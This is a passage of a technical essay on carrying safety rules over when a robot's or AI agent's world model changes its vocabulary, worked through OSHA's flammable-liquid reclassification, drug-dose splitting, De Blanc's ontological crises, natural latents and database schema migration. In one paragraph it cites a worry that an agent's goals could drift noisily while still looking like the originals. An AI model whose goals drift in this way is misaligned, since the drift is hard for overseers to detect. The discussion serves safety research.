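$$\neg P_{\text{some}} = (\neg P)_{\text{all}} \qquad\qquad \neg P_{\text{all}} = (\neg P)_{\text{some}}$$

If it is false that some corresponding old state was flammable, then all of them were non-flammable. To choose between "some" and "all" for an atomic predicate, an engineer can count the negations around it. In a formula that describes what is acceptable, a predicate under an even number of negations takes "all" and one under an odd number takes "some". The "if" part of a conditional counts as one negation, because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". In "if a liquid is flammable, it is in the steel cabinet", "flammable" therefore takes "some" and "in the steel cabinet" takes "all".

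A rule that contains both a limit and a permission does not always need both versions of a predicate. OSHA's rule for service stations limits indoor storage of liquids with flashpoints below 100°F to closed containers holding 60 gallons in total, apart from tanks in special enclosures. It lets stations store and dispense Category 3 liquids with higher flashpoints, and Category 4 liquids, from indoor tanks of up to 120 gallons each. Suppose a robot's model records a liquid's category but not its flashpoint. A Category 3 liquid could then have a flashpoint above or below 100°F, so the robot must count it as flammable for the limit and must not count it as combustible for the permission. One predicate, "possibly flammable", is enough for both, because the permission covers exactly the Category 3 and 4 liquids that the limit leaves out. The robot applies the limit if the predicate is true and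 the permission if it is false.

A specification needs both a "possibly" and a "certainly" version of a predicate if the predicate appears under an even number of negations in one place and an odd number in another. A single yes-or-no column in a translation table cannot supply both, and using them together can leave the robot with no permitted action. Take the rule "a waste liquid goes in the solvent drum if and only if it is flammable". Sending flammable liquids to the drum requires "possibly flammable", while keeping everything else out requires "certainly flammable". A Category 3 liquid is possibly but not certainly flammable, so the translated rule requires the robot both to put it in the drum and to keep it out, which leaves no way to dispose of it. This is safe only if the liquid can safely stay on the bench, and the "never" rule does not specify whether it can.

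One of Doherty and Szałas's examples, about a planned sports centre, is a milder case. A consultant believes that an indoor squash court would mean no loan and a gym would mean taking one out. Either could be built by itself. When the investor forgets about the loan, the "all" version rules out each of them. Doherty and Szałas rightly present this as useful extra information, but in a robot's specification it would remove two permitted actions.

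Engineers can also lose precision by translating each atomic predicate separately when several depend on the same missing variable. "Flammable or not flammable" is true of every liquid. Translating it in parts gives "certainly flammable or certainly not flammable", which is false of Category 3. Such errors make a rule stricter, so they are safe, but translating the whole formula at once avoids them. Doherty and Szałas point out that when requirements are joined by "and", the "all" translation can treat each one separately without losing anything. This often saves a lot of computation, because the computation needed can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

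A safe predicate does not guarantee safety if the new model leaves out some of the robot's possible movements. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) distinguishes a "may" model, which includes every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones, from a "must" model, which includes only behaviours the real system is guaranteed to have. A "never" rule needs a "may" model, because if no behaviour in that model reaches a possibly hazardous state, no real behaviour reaches a hazardous one. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) uses the same argument to prove that programs avoid bad states, and *AbsSynthe* (2014) uses it for controllers. The unsafe states in *AbsSynthe*'s coarse model have to cover all the original unsafe states, so that a controller that wins in the coarse model also wins in the detailed one.

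### Acetone, xylene, kerosene and diesel

Four common liquids show how the possible translations of "flammable" differ. Southern Utah University's *Flammable and Combustible Liquid Hazard Classifications* lists flashpoints below 73°F for acetone, between 73°F and 100°F for p-xylene (one form of xylene), and between 101°F and 140°F for kerosene and diesel. The old rule's limit was 100°F, so the robot had to keep acetone and xylene away from flames but could carry kerosene and diesel past them.

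| Liquids the new rule bans near flames | Acetone | p-Xylene | Kerosene | Diesel | Compared with the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flammable", as now defined | banned | banned | banned | banned | Too strict for flashpoints from 100°F to 199.4°F |
| Categories 1 and 2 | banned | allowed | allowed | allowed | Too lax for flashpoints from 73.4°F to just under 100°F |
| Categories 1 to 3 | banned | banned | banned | banned | Too strict for flashpoints from 100°F to 140°F |
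| Flashpoint below 100°F | banned | banned | allowed | allowed | Exact |

Keeping the word "flammable" gives the same results for these four liquids as banning Categories 1 to 3. Only the unchanged wording would ban a Category 4 liquid, such as one with a flashpoint of 150°F. Someone who tested the translations on these four liquids alone would miss the difference.

Kerosene's classification can also depend on the flashpoint data. NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet* gives its flashpoint as 100°F, exactly on the old boundary. IPCS INCHEM's *Kerosene*, an international safety card, gives 38–52°C (about 100–126°F), and *Kerosene*, from the pocket guide of the US workplace-safety research institute NIOSH, gives 100–162°F. All of these figures make kerosene combustible under the old rule, but NOAA's does so only because the rule counted a liquid as flammable if its flashpoint was *below* 100°F. A programmer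 who wrote "at or below" would ban kerosene. The top of the NIOSH range is also above 140°F, so some kerosene may belong in Category 4. The model should record the actual product's flashpoint where possible. If it has only a range, the "some" translation treats the liquid as flammable whenever the bottom of the range is below 100°F.

OSHA chose the flashpoint for its own standards. The scope of the process-safety rule would have grown if OSHA had left the wording alone, so the rule now refers to a flammable liquid with a flashpoint below 100°F. The Compressed Gas Association had wanted OSHA to use Category 1, for consistency with the international system. The Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates had worried that the limit would rise to 140°F, the top of Category 3. OSHA replied that 140°F would widen the rule, and that Category 1 would narrow it by removing liquids with flashpoints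 from 73°F to just under 100°F.

OSHA's reply understated the effect of using Category 1. That category also requires a boiling point of 95°F or lower, so the change would have removed every Category 2 liquid too, including acetone. OSHA wrote the definitions but still overlooked this condition when comparing them in prose. Calculating the two extensions directly would have revealed the mistake.

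In the flammable-liquids rule itself, OSHA used a longer phrase that names all Category 1 and 2 liquids, plus Category 3 liquids with flashpoints below 100°F. This covers the same liquids as "flashpoint below 100°F", because every Category 1 and 2 liquid has a flashpoint below 73.4°F. In a table on electrical equipment, OSHA writes "Liquids with a flashpoint below 100 °F" and gives the longer phrase in a footnote.

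The longer phrase appears many times in the rule, and in a paragraph on heating equipment the word "Category" is missing before the "3". A human reader can easily see what OSHA meant, but a program that reads the rule might not. A formal specification can avoid this by defining the old predicate once in the new vocabulary, under a new name:

$$\mathit{OldFlammable}(x) \;:=\; \mathit{flashpoint}(x) < 100\,{}^{\circ}\mathrm{F}$$

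Every formula that used the old "flammable" then uses $\mathit{OldFlammable}$. Procter & Gamble suggested a similar approach in its comments to OSHA, saying that if the agency adopted the new boundary for labels, it should keep the 100°F definition in the flammable-liquids rule. The company admitted that such a dual system would cause some confusion. It probably would confuse people, because they would see one word with two meanings, but a specification can give each meaning its own name.

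The new definition still omits the liquid's temperature, which matters to a robot. Under OSHA's current definitions, anyone who heats a Category 3 liquid with a flashpoint of 100°F or more to within 30°F of its flashpoint must follow the stricter rules for liquids with a flashpoint below 100°F. For example, diesel with a flashpoint of 130°F falls under this provision once somebody heats it to 100°F. A world model that records only the flashpoint cannot express this part of the rule.

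OSHA did not restore the old boiling-point boundary in the same way, so pentane and similar liquids also moved to a looser rule on tank vents. Tanks of Category 1 liquids generally need vents that stay closed except when relieving pressure or vacuum, but tanks of Category 2 liquids may have flame arresters instead.

### A dose that becomes two doses

Splitting a quantity is different from splitting a category, because the new parts have to add up. Suppose a hospital system must never give a patient more than 50 mg of a drug in a day. The old model had one variable for the dose. The hospital then installs another pump, and the new model records the amounts from the two pumps as $d_1$ and $d_2$. Each new state determines one old state, since the old dose was the total:

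$$a(d_1, d_2) = d_1 + d_2$$

When the dose is split between two pumps that deliver $d_1$ and $d_2$, the old rule, $\mathit{dose} \le 50$, translates exactly to $d_1 + d_2 \le 50$. Separate limits for each pump would not be equivalent, though someone might be inclined to use them, especially if the software has a separate settings page for each pump.

| New rule | 25 mg + 25 mg | 40 mg + 10 mg | 50 mg + 50 mg | Compared with the old rule |
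|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1 + d_2 \le 50$ | allowed | allowed | forbidden | Exact |
| $d_1 \le 25$ and $d_2 \le 25$ | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | Too strict |
| $d_1 \le 50$ and $d_2 \le 50$ | allowed | allowed | allowed | Permits 100 mg |

The last of these copies the old limit to each new variable, as a search-and-replace would, and so allows twice the maximum dose. Limits of 25 mg each are safe but forbid many acceptable combinations. If we plot $d_1$ against $d_2$, the acceptable doses form a triangle with an area of 1,250, and the 25 mg limits allow a square with an area of 625, so half of the acceptable region is lost. No pair of fixed limits that keeps the total within 50 mg allows a larger area.

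Separate limits can still be the right choice if neither pump can read what the other has delivered. Suppose the controller can read only $d_1$, and the other pump can physically deliver at most 20 mg a day. The "some" translation of the hazard counts a value of $d_1$ as hazardous if some possible $d_2$ would take the total above 50 mg. This happens exactly when $d_1$ is above 30 mg, so the safe rule is $d_1 \le 30$. That bound depends on the 20 mg maximum and must be recalculated if the hospital replaces the other pump.

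The sum is also correct only if both numbers use the same unit, cover the same day, and describe the drug in the same form. If a patient takes part of the dose as tablets, the body may absorb only a fraction of that part, and $a$ would need a conversion factor. A pharmacist has to supply the factor, because neither model's vocabulary determines it.

### Limits on probability

An over-approximated hazard can make a safe system fail verification. *Predicate Abstraction with Indexed Predicates* describes this problem for ordinary yes-or-no properties. A method that checks a program using a limited set of predicates is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but the method may fail to prove a true property because the predicates leave out the detail that makes it true.

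The same thing happens with limits on probability, like those that guaranteed-safe AI would use. Suppose a robot may have at most a 1 percent chance per shift of bringing an old-style flammable liquid near a flame. Imagine that the true chances are as follows, and that no more than one such event can happen in a shift, so the chances add up:

| Liquid the robot brings near a flame | Chance per shift |
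|---|---|
| Category 1 or 2 | 0.1% |
| Category 3, flashpoint below 100°F | 0.3% |
| Category 3, flashpoint 100°F or above | 2.0% |

The true chance of the hazard is 0.4 percent, well within the limit. A verifier whose model records only categories has to count all of Category 3, which gives 2.4 percent, and the robot fails. The "all" translation counts only Categories 1 and 2 and gives 0.1 percent. In general, if the two models agree about how likely the underlying events are,

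$$\Pr(P_{\text{all}}) \le \Pr(P) \le \Pr(P_{\text{some}})$$

where each term is the chance that the event happens at some point in the shift. If the upper figure is within the limit, the system passes. If the lower figure is over the limit, the system really does break the rule. Here the limit lies between them, so the verifier can conclude nothing, and it would be a mistake to report the failed check as evidence that the robot is unsafe.

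An engineer might try to close the gap with an average. If a tenth of the Category 3 containers in the storeroom have flashpoints below 100°F, a tenth of the 2.3 percent is 0.23 percent, which brings the estimated total to 0.33 percent. This is below the true figure because the robot takes the more flammable containers to flames slightly more often than their share of the stock would suggest. The error is small here, but a new work schedule could make it much larger. A world model of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose can return a set of probability distributions, including one in which every Category 3 liquid near a flame is flammable. The verifier would then have to use 2.4 percent again.

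Rates need more care, because a broader predicate can make them look better. Suppose a robot must spill no more than 5 percent of the flammable loads it carries. It carries 10 and spills one, which is 10 percent and breaks the rule. It also carries 90 loads of kerosene and spills none. If the new model counts all 100 loads as flammable, the rate falls to 1 percent and the robot passes. The "some" translation is unsafe here because "flammable" appears in the denominator as well as the numerator. A safe version divides the number of *possibly* flammable loads spilled by the number of *certainly* flammable loads carried, but this may be far too strict, and it is undefined if no loads are certainly flammable.

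### Choices when no exact translation exists

If the new model cannot express the old predicate, engineers can accept an approximation. This is reasonable when the extra restrictions rarely get in the way, as in a laboratory that seldom moves Category 3 liquids. The specification should record that the predicate is an approximation and keep the original definition beside it. If a later revision splits Category 3 at 100°F, engineers can then use the original definition to restore an exact rule. Translating from the approximation, "Categories 1 to 3", would keep an unnecessary ban on kerosene.

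They can also restore the missing variable. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is a standard verification method for finding out which details a model needs. As *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes it, the process starts with a coarse model and, when checking produces a false counterexample, splits the merged states to rule it out. For the robot, the verifier might report a run in which a Category 3 liquid passes a flame. If the engineers find that the liquid could only be kerosene, they can split Category 3 at 100°F and run the verifier again. This rule needs only one yes-or-no variable instead of the full flashpoint. That matters because, as *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* notes, each extra predicate makes a model more precise but also harder to build and analyse.

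Restoring a variable is useful only if the robot can find out its value. A robot that sees only a flame symbol on a label would need access to the data sheets that give flashpoints. Someone else may also control the vocabulary. Intercontinental Chemical Corporation asked OSHA to create six new categories that matched the six old classes, which would have made every old rule easy to translate. OSHA refused because international committees had already set the categories.

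If neither option is acceptable, the people responsible for the rule should decide. OSHA kept translation separate from policy by retaining the old limit and saying that whether the process-safety rule *should* cover more or fewer liquids was outside the scope of the revision. Engineers who maintain a robot's specification usually have less authority than OSHA to change a safety rule, so they have more reason to do the same. They can ask the rule's owners about the cases where the "some" and "all" translations disagree. For the robot, they would ask whether it may carry a Category 3 liquid past a burner when it cannot read the flashpoint, and they would attach a list of the affected liquids, including xylene and kerosene.

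## Finding the correspondence when nobody recorded it

The "some" and "all" translations both start from a known correspondence between new states and old ones. OSHA's staff wrote theirs down, but a system that learns its own world model may replace the old variables without recording how the new ones relate to them. Engineers must then work out the correspondence themselves. They can compare how states behave in the two models, or look for variables that any adequate model of the same surroundings would have to contain. Sometimes an old term turns out to have stood for two different things, and comparing the models cannot settle which one a safety rule was about.

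### Matching states by their behaviour

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied an agent that has a goal defined over the states of its model and then adopts a better model with different states. The goal is a utility function, which scores how desirable each state is. A safety specification is also a function of the model's states, so the same problem arises when those states change.

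Both models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent's sensors give a reading that depends on that state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the transition probabilities between states. A matrix $A$ holds the probability of each reading in each state. The old model's matrices are $T_0$ and $A_0$, and the new model's are $T_1$ and $A_1$. The agent keeps the same actions and sensors, so the two models have at least these in common.

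De Blanc carries the goal over with a stochastic map $\phi$, which takes a new state and returns a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state $t$ is the average utility of the old states it might be:

$$U_1(t)=\sum_s \phi(s\mid t)\,U_0(s)$$

If $\phi$ always returned a single old state with certainty, it would be the function $a$ that makes exact translation possible.

To choose $\phi$, he adds a second map, $\beta$, from old states to new ones. Suppose the agent translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. With good maps, the result should be close to the new model's prediction, so $\beta T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

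He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $q$ becomes a worse approximation to $p$. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best maps minimise

$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\beta T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\beta)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\beta)$$

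The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version here follows his explanation in words.

His test case is a robot in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

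De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Hill-climbing can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and his program found several of these. The table shows $\phi$ from the best of ten runs.

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
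|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility carried over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The corridor's ends in the old model match its ends in the new one, the new middle place resembles two old places about equally, and the goal is mapped to the right-hand end. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer, but allows that someone might, at a stretch, prefer the place one step short of that end, since the corridor is longer than the robot expected.

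He also says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends but overstated for the middle. A round trip from new place 3 returns there with probability 0.276, and is more likely to finish at place 2 (0.360) or place 4 (0.355).

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. The two maps have 40 entries in total for the corridor, and would have two million for two models with a thousand states each.

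### Does the map preserve what people wanted?

One reader of the paper questioned whether anyone needs to construct $\phi$, because the evidence that changes a model usually shows how the old and new states relate. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for converting velocities. This is a fair point about scientists, who explain their revisions, but it helps less with a neural network retrained from scratch. If engineers still have the old model, they can run both models on the same recordings and count how often each new state occurs with each old one. I expect this to work better than comparing matrices, except in situations that the recordings don't include.

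The same reader worried that the mapping could lose detail. Suppose a robot wants to be as far right as possible on a line of ten positions, then learns that there are really a hundred. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, the robot has no reason to move right within a block. Someone replied that $\phi$ is probabilistic, so the utility can change gradually. The corridor is a small example of this. If the old places had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would have 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3.

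The reader proposed considering every utility function whose average over each block equals the block's old value, then choosing the most plausible one, such as the smoothest. This may work for a preference, but it is dangerous for a prohibition. If a forbidden block has a value of −1, a function could assign −2 to half of its positions and 0 to the other half, which preserves the average but allows half of the forbidden block.

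Averaging over $\phi$ causes a similar problem. Suppose a heater stands at old place 3 and the robot must never stop there. The map gives new place 3 a 0.496 probability of being old place 3 only because new place 3 behaves about equally like two old places, so the number is not evidence about where the heater is. The "some" translation is the safe choice because it bans stopping at new places 3 and 4. It still needs a cut-off, because numerical optimisation leaves small probabilities behind. For example, De Blanc's map $\beta$ gives a 0.001 chance that old place 3 is the new left end.

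The most serious objection is that two states can behave alike and still differ in a way that matters to people. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. Suppose a robot carries a sealed drum that holds either solvent or water. The robot cannot open the drum, its sensors give the same reading in both cases, and none of its actions change the contents. The new model also has two states for the drum, labelled 1 and 2. Matching "solvent" to state 1 gives a perfect score of zero, and so does matching it to state 2. Hill-climbing could return either map, and with the wrong one, a rule to keep solvent away from flames would apply to water instead.

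Two different maps can get the same score whenever swapping some of the old states leaves every entry of the old matrices unchanged, because the same swap in the maps then leaves the score unchanged. If the old model predicted fires, solvent and water would have different transitions and the map could distinguish them. The risk of confusing states is therefore greatest for harms that the model doesn't predict and that people have written into the specification by hand.

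Even a unique map can fail to preserve the purpose of a rule. If the robot goes to the right end because the door is there, place 5 is correct, but if its owners wanted it three steps from the entrance at the left end, place 4 is correct. The matrices are the same in both cases.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives a variation in which the goal becomes unclear. The robot is in the second row of a four-column grid and can move only left and right. The top row has a fifth square. The "right end" could be the end of the robot's own row or that fifth square, which the robot cannot reach. De Blanc's method would probably count the end of every row as the goal, because each one looks and behaves like the old right end.

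A mistaken map may also be hard to notice. Pärnpuu reports that the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong saw little danger in an agent with completely scrambled goals that it could not influence. He thought the most dangerous goals were those that pick up a lot of noise but still resemble the originals, because people would struggle to detect the change. The drum is such a case, since the robot would look properly cautious until it took the solvent past a burner.

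Engineers also can't avoid the problem by permanently fixing the agent's vocabulary. Pärnpuu describes a machine that makes diamonds, which its designers defined as arrangements of carbon atoms. If it then observes subatomic particles, it might decide the particles are an illusion and try to make diamonds in some other possible world. Its goal would still be well defined but would no longer be about the diamonds its designers had in mind.

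### Variables that any adequate model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask what properties an old variable must have for its designers to know that it will carry over to a new model they have not yet seen.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their predictions agree, but each explains the observations with a different latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. Call Alice's $\Lambda_A$ and Bob's $\Lambda_B$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

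$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation means that once you know $\Lambda$, one observation gives you no further information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions for two separate regions of the gas. You can work out the temperature from either region, and once you know it, the detailed motions of the molecules in one region give you no further information about those in the other.

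Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can then be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chose, if and only if hers is natural. Because Bob's latent satisfies mediation, it contains all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be computed from either observation alone, so it is part of that shared information and Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy.

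For example, suppose two cameras watch a burner from opposite ends of a laboratory. Each picture shows whether the burner is lit, along with some glare that varies independently between the cameras. "Lit" is a natural latent. A new model drops it and sorts scenes into twelve unnamed types. If the types account for everything the two pictures have in common, the burner must be lit in every scene of a given type or in none of them. "Lit" then translates exactly into a list of types, which engineers can find by generating pictures from each type and applying the old test to them. "The first camera has glare" isn't guaranteed an exact translation, because the second camera gives no information about it.

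Of the two conditions, a predicate in a safety specification needs to satisfy only redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Take two flashpoint tests on samples from the same bottle. The predicate "flashpoint below 100°F" does not explain everything the results have in common, but it satisfies redundancy if either test alone shows which side of the line the liquid is on. A new model that records flashpoints accounts for the agreement between the tests, so it determines the predicate. A model that records only "Category 3" does not account for that agreement, because two samples of turpentine still give more similar results than two random liquids from that category. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that this model determines the predicate, which fits the earlier finding that whole categories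 cannot express the old boundary.

Real tests sometimes disagree, especially near a boundary, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, records the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then repeats the process. She can nearly always predict the first batch's median from the second batch, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. It follows from the theorem that the coin's bias determines the median to within twice this figure, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation halves that bound.

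Almost all of the uncertainty in these averages comes from nearly fair coins, for which it can approach a full bit. A small average error in translating "flammable" could likewise come almost entirely from bottles with flashpoints near 100°F, where a definite answer matters most for safety.

Requiring both models to make the same predictions is also a strong condition, since engineers often replace a model because it predicted badly. De Blanc's corridor doesn't meet this condition, because only the old model predicts that a robot starting at the left end will see the right end after moving right three times. Wentworth and Lorell let the models disagree about other observations, so engineers could look for a part of the world where the predictions still match, but there may be no useful natural latent there. Even if there is, somebody still has to find it inside the new model, which for a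 large neural network raises the separate problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Terms that stood for two things

Redundancy can fail even when both sensors are accurate, if the variable they measure combines two conditions that used to occur together. Suppose the old laboratory model had a variable for whether a burner was off, and a valve sensor and a thermometer that both measured it always agreed in the old data. Then the robot starts arriving within seconds of shutdown, when the gas valve is closed but the metal is still hot enough to ignite vapour. The new model therefore has two variables, "gas closed" and "burner cool".

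This differs from the split of "solvent", which was too coarse but clear in what it covered, so engineers could translate it exactly. "Off" conflated two conditions, one of which can be true of a burner while the other is false at the same moment. More detail about the burner would not show which condition the old rule meant.

The standard example in philosophy is "mass". Relativity distinguishes an object's proper mass $m_0$, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which increases with its speed $v$:

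$$m_{\text{rel}}=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

Newtonian physicists believed that momentum equals mass times velocity and that all observers agree about an object's mass. In relativity, the first belief is true only of relativistic mass and the second only of proper mass, which leaves open which quantity the Newtonians were talking about.

Hartry Field took up such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two the Newtonian term referred to, and that it "partially referred" to both. Others reply that proper mass is the only real mass in relativity, and that Newtonians were referring to it all along. The dispute may make little practical difference to an engineer. If Field is right, no research into the old term's meaning will produce a single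 correct translation, and if he is wrong, the engineer may still be unable to tell which translation is correct.

In either case, engineers can require the rule to hold under every candidate meaning. Philosophers treat vague language similarly, counting a sentence as true if it is true under every way of making its terms precise. The rule "carry flammable liquids past the burner only when it is off" would then require both the gas to be shut off and the burner to be cool. The robot has to wait a few minutes after each shutdown, but the rule is safe whichever condition "off" originally meant.

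For mass, the effect depends on whether the rule sets a maximum or a minimum. Relativistic mass is never smaller than proper mass, so an upper limit on both is the same as an upper limit on relativistic mass. A particle with a proper mass of 1.8 units, moving at 60 percent of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 2.25 units and would break an upper limit of 2. If the rule sets a minimum, proper mass is the stricter reading.

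As with the "some" and "all" translations, an "if and only if" rule can become impossible to follow. A fan that must run if and only if the burner is off would have to both run and stay still just after shutdown. The number of versions can also grow quickly. Ten conflated terms with two meanings each give 1,024 combinations, and more if the same term has different meanings in different rules.

Researchers disagree about how hard these cases are in general. According to Pärnpuu, a "bridge law", which links a term in one theory to a term in another, can handle some changes of model, but two kinds are harder. In the first, many different lower-level states produce the same higher-level fact, as when different gene combinations all give people blue eyes. An agent that knew only one combination would overlook everyone with the others, and a prohibition translated in the same way would miss some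 hazards. Pärnpuu considers the second kind, such as the change from Newtonian physics to relativity, the hardest because the old and new concepts have no logical relation and the agent would need to understand both theories.

That seems too pessimistic about mass, because a simple formula connects the two relativistic quantities and they are equal for an object at rest. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, uses mass as one example of a more hopeful general result. If an old theory and its successor both succeed in some domain, then under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the old theory's success correspond, within that domain, to expressions of the new one. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, likewise proposes judging whether a physical term refers to anything only within the range where its theory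 is accurate.

A rule about the mass of boxes on a shelf is well inside that range. At 10 metres per second, the two masses differ by less than one part in a quadrillion. But safety rules are often written for unusual conditions, which may lie outside the range where the old model worked. In the hot burner example, a correspondence that holds in ordinary use gives no answer.

### A test for when to extend the vocabulary

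Engineers have to notice that the old vocabulary has failed before they can choose between meanings. Olivieri and Hernández (2026), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, propose a test for this. It uses a simple numerical version of sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local descriptions fit together into a global one. The test is for deciding whether adjusting an old theory is enough ("transport") or whether it needs a new concept or constraint ("extension").

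The test uses data from the conditions where the old theory worked, from new conditions, and from an overlap between them. For each candidate theory, a program fits one copy to the old conditions and another to the new ones, and compares their predictions in the overlap. If the copies disagree there, the theory does not "glue". The program then computes an obstruction score, for which lower is better:

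$$\mathrm{Obs}=R_s+R_o+1.5R_t+1.5G+2C+1.5P+0.25K$$

$R_s$, $R_o$ and $R_t$ are the prediction errors of a single overall fit in the old, overlapping and new conditions, and $G$ is the disagreement in the overlap. $C$ penalises broken constraints, such as a speed above that of light. $P$ penalises failure to reproduce the old theory where it worked. $K$ penalises changes to the theory and is higher for extensions.

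Adding velocities shows how this works. The old rule is $w=u+v$, and the relativistic rule is

$$w=\frac{u+v}{1+uv/c^2}$$

With $u$ and $v$ both at half the speed of light, the old rule gives $c$ and the new one gives $0.8c$. At everyday speeds the two results are practically identical. In one test case, the unchanged old rule scored 3.870, the old rule with a polynomial correction scored 0.771, and the relativistic rule scored 0.401 despite the larger penalty for extending the theory.

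Olivieri and Hernández tested the method on 30 cases, five from each of six changes in physics. Three of the changes needed only an adjustment, such as correcting the pendulum formula for wide swings, and three needed an extension. Each case had three to five candidates, so random guessing would get about eight cases right. The table compares the full score with simpler versions.

| Score used to rank the candidates | Correct candidate chosen | Correct choice between adjustment and extension |
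|---|---|---|
| Full obstruction score | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Error in the new conditions only | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All prediction errors plus the charge for change | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Full score without the overlap comparison | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The method clearly works on these cases, but the evidence for its sheaf-theoretic part is weak. Without the overlap comparison, the method chose two more correct candidates and one fewer correct type. Olivieri and Hernández defend the comparison as a way of explaining *why* a theory fails to carry over, which is reasonable, but a difference of one or two cases is too small to show that it improves the decision. The errors were mostly in noisy data about gases, where a partial correction with a smaller penalty scored better than the intended one. Adding wrong candidates, including extensions with the same penalty as the right one,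 did not reduce the number of correct choices.

The cases were also easier than the problem facing a robot's engineers. Olivieri and Hernández supplied the candidate theories, including the correct one, and chose the weights and penalties by hand. Moderate changes to most of the weights made little difference, but a large penalty for change made the method reject necessary extensions. For the burner, somebody would first have to suggest separating "gas closed" from "burner cool". The test could then show that the separation explains the data better, but the engineers would still have to ask whoever wrote the rule which condition they meant, or require both.

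## Carrying predicates through a database schema mapping

Once engineers have a correspondence between the old and new variables, they have to apply it to a whole model, whose terms refer to one another. Database engineers do this whenever they reorganise a company's tables, because they have to move the stored data, the queries and the rules about the data to the new layout. In functorial data migration, a mathematical account of this work, one mapping between the old and new layouts determines how to move the data and how to translate the rules.

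### A database as a graph

Spivak (2010), in *Functorial Data Migration*, treats a database's layout, or schema, as a graph. Each table is a point, and each column is an arrow from its table to the table its entries refer to. Plain values such as names and temperatures have their own one-column tables. An instance fills the tables with rows, so each arrow becomes a function from rows to entries.

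A path is a sequence of arrows followed in turn. A schema's constraints are path equations, each of which requires two paths to always lead to the same entry. In Spivak's example, one path finds a working landline phone's region from its area code, and the other finds it from the phone's physical location. The two always agree for landlines but often disagree for mobile phones, because people travel.

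A schema mapping $F : C \to D$ sends each table of the old schema $C$ to a table of the new schema $D$, and each old column to a path of new columns. It must also respect the constraints, so if $C$ declares $p = q$, then $F(p) = F(q)$ must follow from the equations of $D$. Mathematicians call a schema, viewed as a graph with equations, a category and the mapping a functor, hence the term "functorial".

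### Three ways to move the data

Suppose the laboratory robot's old database had two tables. *Sheet* listed flashpoints from data sheets, and *Shelf* listed where the robot had seen each liquid.

| *Sheet* row | Name | Flashpoint |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | turpentine | 95°F |
| s2 | paint thinner | 104°F |
| s3 | cyclohexanone | 111°F |

| *Shelf* row | Name | Place |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | turpentine | burner bench |
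| b2 | paint thinner | storeroom |
| b3 | p-xylene | burner bench |

The new database has a single table, *Bottle*, with columns for name, flashpoint and place. The mapping $F$ sends both old tables to *Bottle* and each old column to the new column of the same name. Spivak works through a merger with the same structure, with social security numbers in one table and salaries in the other.

The simplest operation, $\Delta$ (delta), runs backwards and turns new data into old. To fill an old table, it copies the relevant columns of the new table that $F$ assigns to it:

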